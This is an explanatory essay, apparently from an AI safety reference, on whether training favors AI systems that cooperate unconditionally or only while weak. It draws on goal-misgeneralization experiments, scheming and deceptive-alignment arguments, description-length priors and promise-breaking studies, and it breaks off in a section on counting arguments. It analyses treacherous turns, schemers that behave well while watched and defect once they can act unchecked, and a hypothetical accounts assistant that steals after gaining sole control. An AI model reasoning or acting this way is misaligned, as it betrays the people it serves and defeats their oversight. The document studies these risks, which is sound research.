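# Simplicity bias and whether training favors unconditional or weakness-dependent cooperation in AI

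## Which two policies are being compared, and why does training treat them alike?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning system to settle on a simple solution when several solutions fit its training data equally well. Machine learning researchers study it mainly to explain why large neural networks perform well on data they weren't trained on. It also bears on a problem in AI safety. Developers reward AI systems for cooperating while people can still correct, retrain or switch off those systems. A system trained this way may one day be able to do without people or overrule them. It might keep cooperating, or it might have learned to cooperate only while it is the weaker party, in which case it would stop when people most needed it to cooperate.

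Both policies produce the same behavior in training, so nobody can tell from that behavior which one a system has learned. What it learns depends on the kind of solution training favors when several score equally, and training may favor simpler ones.

### How a model comes by its behavior

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation an agent can meet. In a chatbot or a coding agent, a neural network computes the policy, and the network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine which policy it is. Training changes the weights by gradient descent. An algorithm scores the network's current outputs, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. The score may be a loss, a measure of error that training reduces, or a reward, which training increases.

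Developers of large language models run this procedure in stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning then continues training on narrower material. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual sequence after pretraining as supervised fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, the network learns from rewards for its own actions. Some of these stages are meant specifically to shape the values the system will act on, and a developer who wants a cooperative AI works toward that mainly in those stages.

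### Two policies with one training record

Suppose the AI is weak throughout training. It has little power, meaning it could do little against people's wishes, and high dependence, meaning it needs people a great deal to get what it pursues. An AI with the *unconditional policy* cooperates with people whatever the balance of power. An AI with the *weakness-gated policy* cooperates while it is weak or dependent on people, and defects once it is neither. To defect is to take a gain at the expense of a partner who would have been better off with cooperation. The gate is the part of the policy that checks the condition and switches the behavior. It could be a fixed rule or a fresh calculation each time.

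| | Unconditional policy | Weakness-gated policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI weak or dependent (all of the training data) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| AI strong and independent (none of the training data) | Cooperates | Defects |

The two policies earn exactly the same average reward in training. Let d(s) be how often situation s turns up in training, and r(s, a) the reward for taking action a in it. The average reward of a policy π is then the sum of d(s) · r(s, π(s)) over all situations. d(s) is zero for every situation in the lower row, so those terms are zero whatever the policy does there. The two policies choose the same action in every situation in the upper row, so the remaining terms are equal. The same argument applies to a loss. Adding more data would not change this if the new data also came from the upper row.

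A little data from the lower row may not break the tie either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study agents that could learn either the intended goal or a proxy, a different goal that calls for the same behavior in most training levels. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. Such levels give no training signal against the proxy. Suppose a share α of the levels do distinguish the goals, and the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that does perfectly elsewhere and fails in all of those levels loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the best possible score by up to some ε, so it can stop at the wrong policy whenever α is no larger than ε.

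The same difficulty arises with honesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) compare an AI that reports what it believes with an AI that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both AIs get perfect scores. The paper proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior is guaranteed to produce the honest agent. The theorem leaves open whether training produces the honest agent nearly always or hardly ever.

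Inductive bias settles such cases. It is whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples, and proved that a learner without bias can do no better than memorize. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) lists Mitchell's examples of useful biases, which include one toward simplicity and generality.

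A large network can represent both the unconditional and the weakness-gated policy, so a bias toward one has to rank it above the other rather than rule the other out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this kind of preference a "soft inductive bias". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that in deep learning the preference is implicit in the algorithm, not added deliberately, and that researchers have to identify it afterwards, for instance as a preference for weights of small overall size. Whether that is the right measure of simplicity is disputed. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute the choice between equally good solutions to both inductive biases and random effects, such as the initial values of the weights.

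### Two conditions that resemble weakness

An AI might cooperate only with those who cooperate back, so that its cooperation depends on its partner's conduct. Such an AI would still treat a decent person well after gaining overwhelming power, and while weak it might refuse to work for someone who had cheated it. A weakness-gated AI would work for the cheater while weak and stop treating the decent person well once it had overwhelming power. Developers can also easily train on both sides of the reciprocal condition, with partners who cooperate and partners who don't, by including some dishonest or hostile partners in the training data.

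Behaving well only under observation is harder to distinguish from weakness gating. Suppose a coding agent has almost no power and believes that nobody will ever read its work. It will cut corners if its good behavior depends on observation, but do the job properly if its good behavior depends on weakness. If the agent then gains power that people can observe but cannot take back, the observation-dependent agent keeps cooperating, while the weakness-gated agent defects openly. The two conditions overlap in practice, because an observer who can shut an AI down is one of the things that make it weak, and an AI that calculates its chances would consider both. They still require different tests. A secret check can expose an AI that behaves well only when watched, but it can't reveal weakness gating, because the AI is just as weak during a secret check as during an open one.

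### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of such a tie uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't trained on. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so agents can train on any number of them.

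Three years later, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the coin's fixed position in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, then put it in levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent was still good at getting through levels, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it.

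Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and put a number on the agent's indifference. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which sounds like a partial success until one sees the baseline. A program that blindly cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from nothing more than avoiding monsters and lava. (Their scoring differs from that of the original experiment, so the two sets of results do not line up.)

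Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the levels. As the share rose, the agents less often ran past the coin to the end. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the forum post that accompanied the paper, read the chart of these results as showing a threefold drop in such failures at 2 percent. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when training included random coins. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a stronger claim, citing the same experiment as showing that 2 percent prevents the failure. In their own maze games, ordinary training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10 percent of the total in two environments and about 1 percent in a third, so the CoinRun result does not establish a general threshold.

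In the replication that Shah and colleagues describe in an appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization*, training with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent seek them anywhere.

"Run to the end" was only one of several goals that fit the CoinRun agent's training as well as "get the coin" did. The agent consisted of an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. When Koch and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor and critic had therefore generalized differently from the same training. Comparing only two cooperation policies is a similar simplification, because the lower row of the table could hold any number of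 other behaviors.

The experimenters suspect that the agent learned to "move as far right as possible" because that is a simple rule for action. The simple rule was the wrong one in CoinRun, but it may be the right one for cooperation, since the policy people want has no condition. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that something other than reward determines which of two equally rewarded policies an AI learns, but poor evidence that the AI will learn the wrong one.

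Two other cases from Shah and colleagues are closer to the problem of the gate, because in each the trainers wanted a conditional behavior and the condition hardly varied. In one, an agent in a grid world earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields against the monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. It did so somewhat less than before, so its behavior fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". In the other case, the language model Gopher was shown ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown letters, whose values it had to ask for. When given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Both systems tended to drop the condition, which is mildly encouraging for unconditional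 cooperation. But the paper was collecting failures, and dropping the condition counts as a failure when the intended behavior is conditional. Gopher also learned from its prompt, not by gradient descent.

When training rewards two policies equally, small details can also determine which one an agent learns. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went for the star, preferring color to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version and traced the preference to which color channel the agent happened to use to detect its goal. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could reverse the preference. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than color. A simple ranking of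 objects correctly predicted which of two objects their agents would favor in 89.73% of pairs held back from the fitting, although training hadn't required such consistency. An AI's behavior in the untrained row could likewise be consistent but hard to predict from its training reward.

### Why nobody can simply fill in the lower row

In CoinRun the remedy was safe, because moving a coin harms no one. The matching remedy for cooperation is to give the AI the upper hand, see what it does, and train it on the result. In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls contexts in which an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". The AI might, for example, be able to escape its developers' control or take over the world. "Input" covers the AI's whole situation, including its history and the means available to it, and not only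 the text in front of it. Developers could directly test whether an AI would refuse such an option by offering it, but if the AI accepts, they may not get a second attempt. They must therefore train and test on safe inputs and rely on the good behavior carrying over to dangerous ones, a problem that Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

Only some of the inputs in the lower row are dangerous. Developers can train an AI on cases where it holds power over another player in a game, or over a small sum of money, with no chance of catastrophe. They can also try to make an AI believe that it has a real chance to go rogue when it has none. Carlsmith doubts that this will work reliably on an AI cleverer than its testers, which may recognize the test and wait for a real opportunity. Safe tests also become scarcer as AIs become more capable, because an AI that is good enough at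 hacking or manipulation has dangerous options almost everywhere.

Carlsmith does not think this makes the case hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. He also imagines an AI trained to leave alone a button that would give it more computing power, but never trained around Miami Dolphins fans. Its developers could also leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, check that the restraint carries over to each group, and then expect it to carry over to Dolphins fans, provided that the AI is not trying to mislead them. Carlsmith acknowledges that the analogy is weak in one respect, because the change from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any change that developers can test beforehand. A weakness-gated AI would pass all the tests with football fans, since the team a person supports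 does not affect the balance of power between the AI and humans.

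## What inside a model could make it cooperate only while it is weak?

The definition of a weakness-gated policy covers only an AI's behavior. At least four mechanisms inside a network could produce that behavior. Training would have to build something different for each, so an argument that training disfavors one may not apply to another.

| Mechanism | What the network must represent | What it computes in every training episode | What ends cooperation |
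|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Its own power or dependence, a threshold, and a second way of behaving | Whether its power is above the threshold | The reading crosses the threshold |
| Calculated cooperation | A goal other than cooperation, and how people would respond to its actions | Whether cooperating serves that goal better than defecting | Defecting comes out ahead |
| Habit | Cues that accompany dependence, such as a request for approval | Whether the cues are present | The cues disappear |
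| Learned character | A character, including how power would change it | What that character would do next | The situation resembles one in which the character turns |

The differences show up in the case of an assistant that manages a firm's accounts. It drafts the payments, and a finance director approves each one and can revoke the assistant's access at any time. Then the director leaves and the firm gives the assistant sole control, so that nobody else at the firm can make or stop a payment. Cooperating means paying only what the firm owes, before and after the handover. The bank, the courts and the assistant's developer remain in place.

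### An explicit rule

The most literal gate is a rule that uses a power detector to make the model cooperate if it is weak and defect otherwise. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post about how training shapes what drives an AI, gives an example of a computation with this general form: when a trash classifier activates near the center of a robot's visual field, it triggers a routine for grabbing. The classifier is useful in training because trash is only sometimes there. A power detector, however, would give the same reading in every training episode, so the routine for defecting would never run.

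People who object that a gate is extra machinery seem to have this mechanism in mind. The objection is reasonable against an explicit rule, since the detector, the threshold and the second routine all take up capacity without increasing reward. But a capable model might already track its own power for other purposes, and the rule would then need only a new connection and a behavior for it to trigger.

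What the accounts assistant does after the handover depends on what its detector measures. If the detector measures whether anyone at the firm can overrule the assistant, the reading changes that day and the assistant starts stealing, even if the bank is sure to notice and the assistant has no use for the money. If the detector measures power over people in general, the handover doesn't change the reading and the assistant doesn't start stealing.

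### Calculated cooperation

Cooperation is *calculated* when an agent cooperates because it has worked out that doing so serves another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called one possible result the treacherous turn. The wiki entry *Treacherous Turn* explains that a weak agent may do best by trading and coordinating with others, and so appear to have their interests at heart. Once it is capable enough to take what it wants by force and resist attempts to shut it down, cooperating no longer serves its goal.

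A little arithmetic shows how the condition arises. Let C be the value of continuing to cooperate, measured by the AI's own goal. Let G be the value of defecting successfully, L the value of trying and failing, and p the probability of success. The AI defects when

p · G + (1 − p) · L > C,

or, provided that G is greater than L, when p > (C − L) / (G − L). With C = 10, G = 100 and L = 0, it cooperates as long as its chance of success is below 10 percent and defects above that. More power raises p. Dependence lowers G, because an AI that still needs people gains less by turning on them. C includes the value of any later chance to defect, so a weak AI that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait.

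The AI always takes the action with the highest expected value, whether it is weak or strong. Its behavior changes because p or G has changed. The formula contains no separate gate, just as a driver needs no special mechanism to take another route when a road closes. Any model that plans well already estimates whether its actions will work and how people will react. A coding agent, for example, must do this before it runs a command that needs someone's permission. Training could not remove these estimates without damaging the planning that earns reward on ordinary tasks.

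The objection that a gate is extra machinery therefore doesn't apply, as stated, to calculated cooperation. A model that plans may instead need something extra to cooperate unconditionally, namely a motivation that rules out defecting even when the calculation favors it. The objection could be restated as a claim about the effort of calculating, or as a claim that a direct motivation to cooperate is simpler than whatever goal the AI would otherwise calculate from. Carlsmith and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger address the comparison between goals in their simplicity arguments.

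In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith sorts an AI's incentives into satisfaction with its best legitimate option, inhibition against going rogue, aversion to a failed attempt, and ambition for the power at stake. Calculated cooperation relies heavily on aversion to failure, which restrains an AI less as failure becomes less likely, whereas inhibition need not weaken in this way.

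The best-known calculating AI is the schemer, which Carlsmith (2023) defines in *Scheming AIs* as an AI that understands its training and seeks reward there specifically to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He is concerned mainly because a very wide variety of goals would motivate this strategy if it works. He estimated a chance of about 25 percent that a goal-directed AI would be a schemer if it were somewhat more capable than humans, understood its situation and was trained with ordinary methods.

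Calculated cooperation includes more than scheming. The behavioral selection post also describes "fitness-seekers", which want reward itself, or influence over how the deployed AI behaves, and cooperate when doing so helps them get it. An AI might also cooperate because it needs the electricity, without considering training.

Sole control of the accounts is neither necessary nor sufficient for a calculating accounts assistant to defect. After the handover, it steals only if money serves its goal and it expects to keep the money. The bank can freeze a transfer and the developer can retrain the assistant, so p may still be too low, and the assistant might then keep perfect books for years. It might also have stolen before the handover if it had found a payment that the director would approve without reading.

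### A habit tied to cues

A habit could make a model cooperate only while it is weak, even if the model has no goal and no concept of power. Suppose an assistant always had approval requests on the screen during training, and reward strengthened the connections that led from those requests to careful bookkeeping. The requests appear while the assistant depends on others, so the habit operates while it is weak. When the requests disappear, the assistant may stop being careful.

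An assistant that loses its good habit might only become sloppy. Its policy counts as weakness-gated only if something else in the network then pushes it to defect. The habit also depends on the cue rather than on the director's actual power. If the firm left a dummy approval box on the screen after the director's departure, the assistant would carry on as before. If the firm redesigned the form while the director was still in charge, the assistant might misbehave even though she could stop every payment. A calculating assistant that understood its position would do neither.

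The behavioral selection post calls a collection of such partial motivations a "kludge" and notes that a kludge can earn as much reward in training as a single overarching goal. Training works against very piecemeal kludges because each new environment for which the AI has no existing habit strengthens more general motivations that do apply there, much as language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing texts. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motivation for each could be enough.

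### A character that power would change

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, training might not need to build a gate that makes cooperation depend on weakness. Human writing has many subordinates whose loyalty ends once they are in charge, and a network could reuse such a character. Marks and colleagues expect deep learning to favor reuse, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates. But human writing also has characters who stay loyal after gaining power, so a bias toward reuse doesn't by itself favor either weakness-dependent or unconditional cooperation.

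Documents about an AI can also give it a conditional behavior directly. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it had been told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Stories about AIs that serve people until they no longer have to could conceivably make a model's cooperation conditional in the same way. Models do pick up details from such stories. When Claude Opus 4's reasoning began with a planted phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model named the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

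The Assistant could also stop cooperating without ever having planned to. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that the network is simulating a story like the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which the Assistant is helpful at first and later becomes corrupt. The Assistant would be sincere until then, because its corruption would come from the plot rather than from its intentions. They also consider an "actor", a second character with goals of its own who plays the part of the Assistant. An actor that played the part only while doing so served its goals would be cooperating by calculation, so one mechanism can contain another.

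The accounts assistant's behavior would depend largely on what kind of story the handover resembles. A letter thanking a trusted treasurer and a note to an overworked bookkeeper who now holds the only key confer the same power but suggest different continuations. A calculating assistant would care about the wording only for what it revealed about the chance of getting caught.

### What the extra reasoning costs

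Habits are quick, and an explicit rule needs only one comparison. Calculation takes longer, and writers on scheming call this extra time "speed costs". Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra reasoning into three parts. The schemer must work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It must keep checking whether the time to defect has come, without falling into a trap. If it wants to undermine its overseers in the meantime, for instance by planting flaws in the code it writes, it must also avoid discovery. This last part is optional because, until its opportunity arrives, a schemer can behave exactly like an AI that only wants reward.

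Those most worried about scheming tend to reply that a sophisticated model would quickly notice that good behavior serves its goals and would have little trouble telling real opportunities to misbehave from fake ones. Carlsmith finds it plausible that deciding to behave well is easy, but less plausible that checking for real opportunities is. He compares the schemer to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state, where the police keep laying traps and control much of what that person knows. Checking too much takes effort away from the task and lowers reward, while waiting too long gives people time to improve their safeguards. But in most training episodes the choice would not be difficult. For example, an assistant whose every payment needs a director's approval can easily see that theft would fail.

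Carlsmith also makes an estimate for a network that has 1,000 layers and performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1 percent of the computation available for the task. He compares this with the most that a schemer might save by having a goal that is simpler to represent, which he puts at 0.0001 percent of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal. He calls the estimate hazy, and a percentage of computation is hard to compare with a percentage of parameters. The estimate may not hold for models that can reason in parallel or remember an earlier decision, and he adds that both quantities could easily be lost in the noise of training.

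Training may not penalize the extra steps at all. A reader's comment on the behavioral selection post points out that slowness would seem to count against a way of thinking only if it lowers reward. Tight time limits would therefore discourage long calculation, but letting a model write pages of reasoning before it answers would not. OpenAI reports elaborate reasoning about evaluation and training in some scenarios by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, so that training had evidently not removed it. OpenAI notes in the same report that a model can correctly recognize an alignment test and still be wrong about which answer the test rewards. Such mistakes may be a greater disadvantage of this reasoning than the extra steps it takes.

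An AI could avoid most of the computation by calculating once and storing the conclusion, "cooperate". Carlsmith notes that gradient descent might then fix that conclusion in place and discard the goal that led to it. The behavioral selection post describes the same process as an instrumental goal becoming a terminal one. The AI would be left with a habit of cooperating or a plain motivation to cooperate, and neither would lapse just because defection became advantageous. Pressure for speed therefore disfavors calculated cooperation but hardly affects an explicit rule.

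Carlsmith mentions one more possible handicap, to which he gives little weight. Someone who stacks bricks for a million years because he loves it will probably be better at it than someone who does it for the eventual pay. Similarly, an AI that cares directly about accurate books might outperform one that keeps them accurate for another purpose.

### Would training produce anything like honor?

An AI might also keep its promises because it is disposed to, without calculating whether doing so benefits it. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attribute this disposition in humans to an accident of evolution that they doubt gradient descent will repeat. They argue that keeping promises benefits people by earning them a reputation, but the benefit is distant, and natural selection had difficulty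 finding genes that would make people keep their word only when their reputation was at stake. An instinctive distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve.

Their account of evolution is partly encouraging for unconditional cooperation, because in it a simpler disposition evolves when a finely conditional one is too hard to find. But they also argue that even human honor often fails across large differences in power. European colonizers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and many people who rose to power betrayed their backers. An AI that acquired human-like honor might therefore also acquire a tendency to cooperate only while it is weak.

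Promise-keeping in current models looks fairly shallow, though the tests are artificial. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a public promise to play a certain move in a one-round game, then let them choose in private. The models broke the promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios, and when they did, most of them usually showed no sign in their reasoning of having noticed. However, a person might not feel bound by an assigned promise either.

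The companion study *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested groups of five agents that wrote private plans, announced their actions and then acted, over ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of Claude Opus 4.6 never broke their word in a game where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward, but did so 61.9 percent of the time in one where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had already stated the deviation in their private plans in over 90 percent of cases, which looks calculated. But in the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements. A broken announcement also doesn't always mean defection. Llama-4-Maverick agents splitting a restaurant bill kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off.

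Carlsmith thinks that safety requires much less than honor. An AI has to reject options for going rogue, but its reasons need not resemble a person's. He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same honest behavior in training. The second AI may still be honest in the new situations that matter, just as an image classifier can recognize unfamiliar cats without seeing them as people do. The AI uses schmonesty to rule out actions, not to search for the most schmonest action in the universe, where small differences between the two concepts could become enormous. He also observes that language models acquire concepts such as honesty early in training, whereas humans could not have evolved to be motivated by reproductive fitness itself, a concept they lacked until recently.

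Carlsmith doesn't regard the problem as solved. A constraint gives way when the stakes are high if it has too little weight, and makes the AI useless if it has too much. An AI that pursues a long-term goal hard enough may find a harmful route that its constraints don't cover, and more power gives it both more routes and more reason to look for them. The two sides are also partly discussing different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that weaker AIs may keep deals, but expect this to fail once an AI becomes superintelligent. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, though he too calls superintelligences with alien motives extremely scary. The accounts assistant gains power at the handover without becoming more intelligent, so Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence doesn't settle what it will do.

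Schmonesty, a slightly wrong concept of honesty, could still make cooperation depend on the AI's weakness. "Be honest with anyone who can overrule you" matches honesty in every episode where people can overrule the AI, and departs from it only when they no longer can. Carlsmith replies that a slightly wrong concept could go wrong in many ways, and nobody has shown that such a dangerous departure is the likely one. An accounts assistant that has learned to refuse payments the firm does not owe will stay honest after the handover, when the director can no longer stop payments. If it has instead learned to refuse payments the director would stop, it will not stay honest, but its books before the handover would look the same.

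## Does a preference for short descriptions favor unconditional cooperation?

"Cooperate with people" is a shorter instruction than "cooperate with people until they can no longer stop you", so if training favors policies with short descriptions, it should favor the one without the condition. This argument is strong when the alternative is a policy of cooperation plus an exception. It is much weaker when the alternative is an AI that has some other goal and works out that it should cooperate for now, because a complete description of that AI might be shorter than that of an unconditional cooperator.

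### The price of a ten-bit gate

A policy's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language. In a programming language, the length of the shortest program that carries out the policy is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. No algorithm can calculate K in every case, so researchers use substitutes, such as the compressed size of a record of the policy's behavior.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to turn such lengths into probabilities. A policy whose program is K bits long gets a weight of 2^−K, which is the chance of producing that program by choosing each bit with a coin flip. The weights a learner holds before seeing any data are called its prior.

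Suppose the unconditional policy takes K bits and a gate adds 10. The two policies then have weights of 2^−K and 2^−(K+10), so the gated policy is 2^10 = 1,024 times less likely before training. This ratio is the same whether K is a thousand or a billion. Training doesn't change it if the two policies behave identically in training, because Bayes' rule multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gives to the training data, and that probability is the same for both.

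### Many possible gates

An AI could, however, have any of many gates. It might cooperate until it controls its own servers, until it has copied itself abroad, or until it can do without its developer's money. The combined probability of these policies might be high even if each one is very unlikely. If there were 1,024 gates of 10 bits each, the combined weight of the gated policies would equal that of the unconditional policy.

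They could not add up to more, because a language has room for only so many short codes. Take a code in which no code word is the beginning of another, so that a reader can always tell where a word ends. The Kraft inequality states that if the code words have lengths ℓ1, ℓ2 and so on, then

2^−ℓ1 + 2^−ℓ2 + … ≤ 1.

To see why, we can imagine all endless sequences of coin flips. A fraction 2^−ℓ of them begin with any given code word of length ℓ. No sequence can begin with two different code words, because the shorter word would then be the beginning of the longer one, which the code forbids. The fractions therefore don't overlap, so they add up to at most 1.

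Now describe every policy by writing out the unconditional policy in K bits and adding a single bit. A 0 means that there is no gate, and a 1 means that the code for a gate comes next. The unconditional policy weighs 2^−(K+1), and a policy whose gate code has length ℓ weighs 2^−(K+1) · 2^−ℓ. The gated policies together weigh

2^−(K+1) · (2^−ℓ1 + 2^−ℓ2 + …) ≤ 2^−(K+1),

which is no more than the unconditional policy weighs alone, however many gates there are.

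This guarantees only even odds, far short of 1,024 to 1, but the real odds should be better. The gate codes also have to cover conditions that do vary in training, such as the day of the week or the user's language. An AI that defected on Tuesdays would lose reward, so training eliminates such policies. This reduces the total weight of the gated policies without reducing the weight of the unconditional one.

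The result depends on how many bits it takes to specify "no gate". If it takes c bits, the unconditional policy gets a share 2^−c of the weight, and all the rest can go to the gated policies. At three bits, the gated policies could outweigh the unconditional one by 7 to 1.

A more important assumption is that every gated policy contains the unconditional one. This is true of a cooperative model with an explicit rule added to it. But an AI that cooperates by calculation does not contain the unconditional policy, so the inequality in this form does not limit its weight.

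### An AI that starts from another goal

Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that such an AI could easily have the shorter description. By "deceptive alignment" he means roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming. He assumes training so thorough that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want, whatever its reasons for doing it.

Hubinger then borrows an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, and an AI like him has the developers' goal written into it. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible requires, and an AI like him has a pointer to where the developers' goal can be found. Blaise Pascal would rather study mathematics but follows the Bible because he is afraid of hell, and an AI like him has a goal of its own and infers that it should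 behave well. Hubinger counts one Christ, several Luthers and an enormous number of Pascals, because an AI with almost any long-term goal will be a Pascal.

He makes the same point in terms of length by dividing a model into a world model, a procedure for finding good plans, and a goal:

length of the AI = length of world model + length of planning procedure + length of goal.

All three AIs have to understand the world and plan well, so he treats the world model and the planning procedure as equally long in each, with only the goals differing. The goal of a Christ gets longer as the developers' wishes get more complicated, while "gold coins, forever" stays the same length. The model works out at runtime that good behavior leads to gold coins, so this conclusion doesn't have to be stored in its weights and adds nothing to the description.

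Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to describe and "gold coins, forever" takes 20. The calculating AI is then 1,024 times more likely than the cooperative one. The Kraft inequality still holds, but it applies to the list of goals, where a 30-bit entry gets about a billionth of the available weight. Hubinger's calculation compares cooperation with everything else an AI could want, whereas every description in the earlier calculation began with cooperation, so its only competitors were its own gated versions.

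Robert Kirk objected to this decomposition in a comment on the forum version of the talk. He argued that a deceptive AI has to please its trainers, so its world model must contain a full account of what they want, and its planning procedure must be able to refer to that account. A cooperative AI could use the same reference as its goal. The description of the intended goal would then be about as long as that of "gold coins", which is also only a reference to something in the world model.

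Hubinger partly anticipates this in the talk when he discusses the Luthers. He thinks a pointer is hard to get right, because "whatever the person in that chair says" and "whatever the head of the company says" refer to the same person until someone else sits in the chair. He compares such an AI to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother. This is a real difficulty for an AI that is supposed to obey a particular source of instructions, but it seems less serious for one that only needs to point at honesty or at not harming people.

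Hubinger concedes that a deceptive AI needs more computation than an honest one, but he doesn't expect a preference for speed to help much. He cites a graph of language models trained to translate, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data. Developers who want good performance will therefore avoid such models. But if simplicity means using few parameters, the smallest model is also the simplest, so the graph counts against that measure of simplicity too.

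### How much is a bit worth?

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other AIs, but he thinks the difference may be very small. A schemer would also need a concept of honesty, so Carlsmith considers only how many parameters it takes to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15. Fifty bits are enough to give each one its own label. If each bit takes up one parameter, pointing to the intended goal takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest goal available, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

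Fifty bits are a negligible share of the network, but under the 2^−K prior they change the probability by a factor of 2^50, about 10^15, whatever the network's size. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume such a prior. The explanation for a simplicity bias that he finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that earn reward. If that is the reason, 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matter, and neither do the 10 that a gate might need. Anyone who dismisses the advantage of the schemer's simpler goal because it saves so few parameters must therefore also dismiss the disadvantage of the gate's extra length.

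Hubinger describes the problem as being some number of bits "underwater" and says he doesn't know the number. He thinks a modest change to training might make up the difference if it is 10, but developers might have to rebuild their training methods completely if it is 10,000.

Carlsmith points out that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, and for nothing else, it should produce an AI with the simplest possible long-term goal. That goal might be maximizing hydrogen, even if training was all about gold coins and hydrogen never came up. He doubts this would happen. One could reply that a goal takes less description when training keeps drawing attention to it, but that would also shorten the description of the goal the developers intended.

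He also questions why a preference for simplicity should extend to goals. Simple theories tend to predict the world well because many patterns in the world are simple. A goal doesn't predict anything, so simplicity can't make it more accurate. This removes one reason to expect training to favor simple goals, though a learner could still apply a general preference for simplicity to goals even though it doesn't help there.

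### Counting arguments

Hubinger's crowd of Pascals is an example of a counting argument. The May 2026 forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, a draw from the space will probably be an X.

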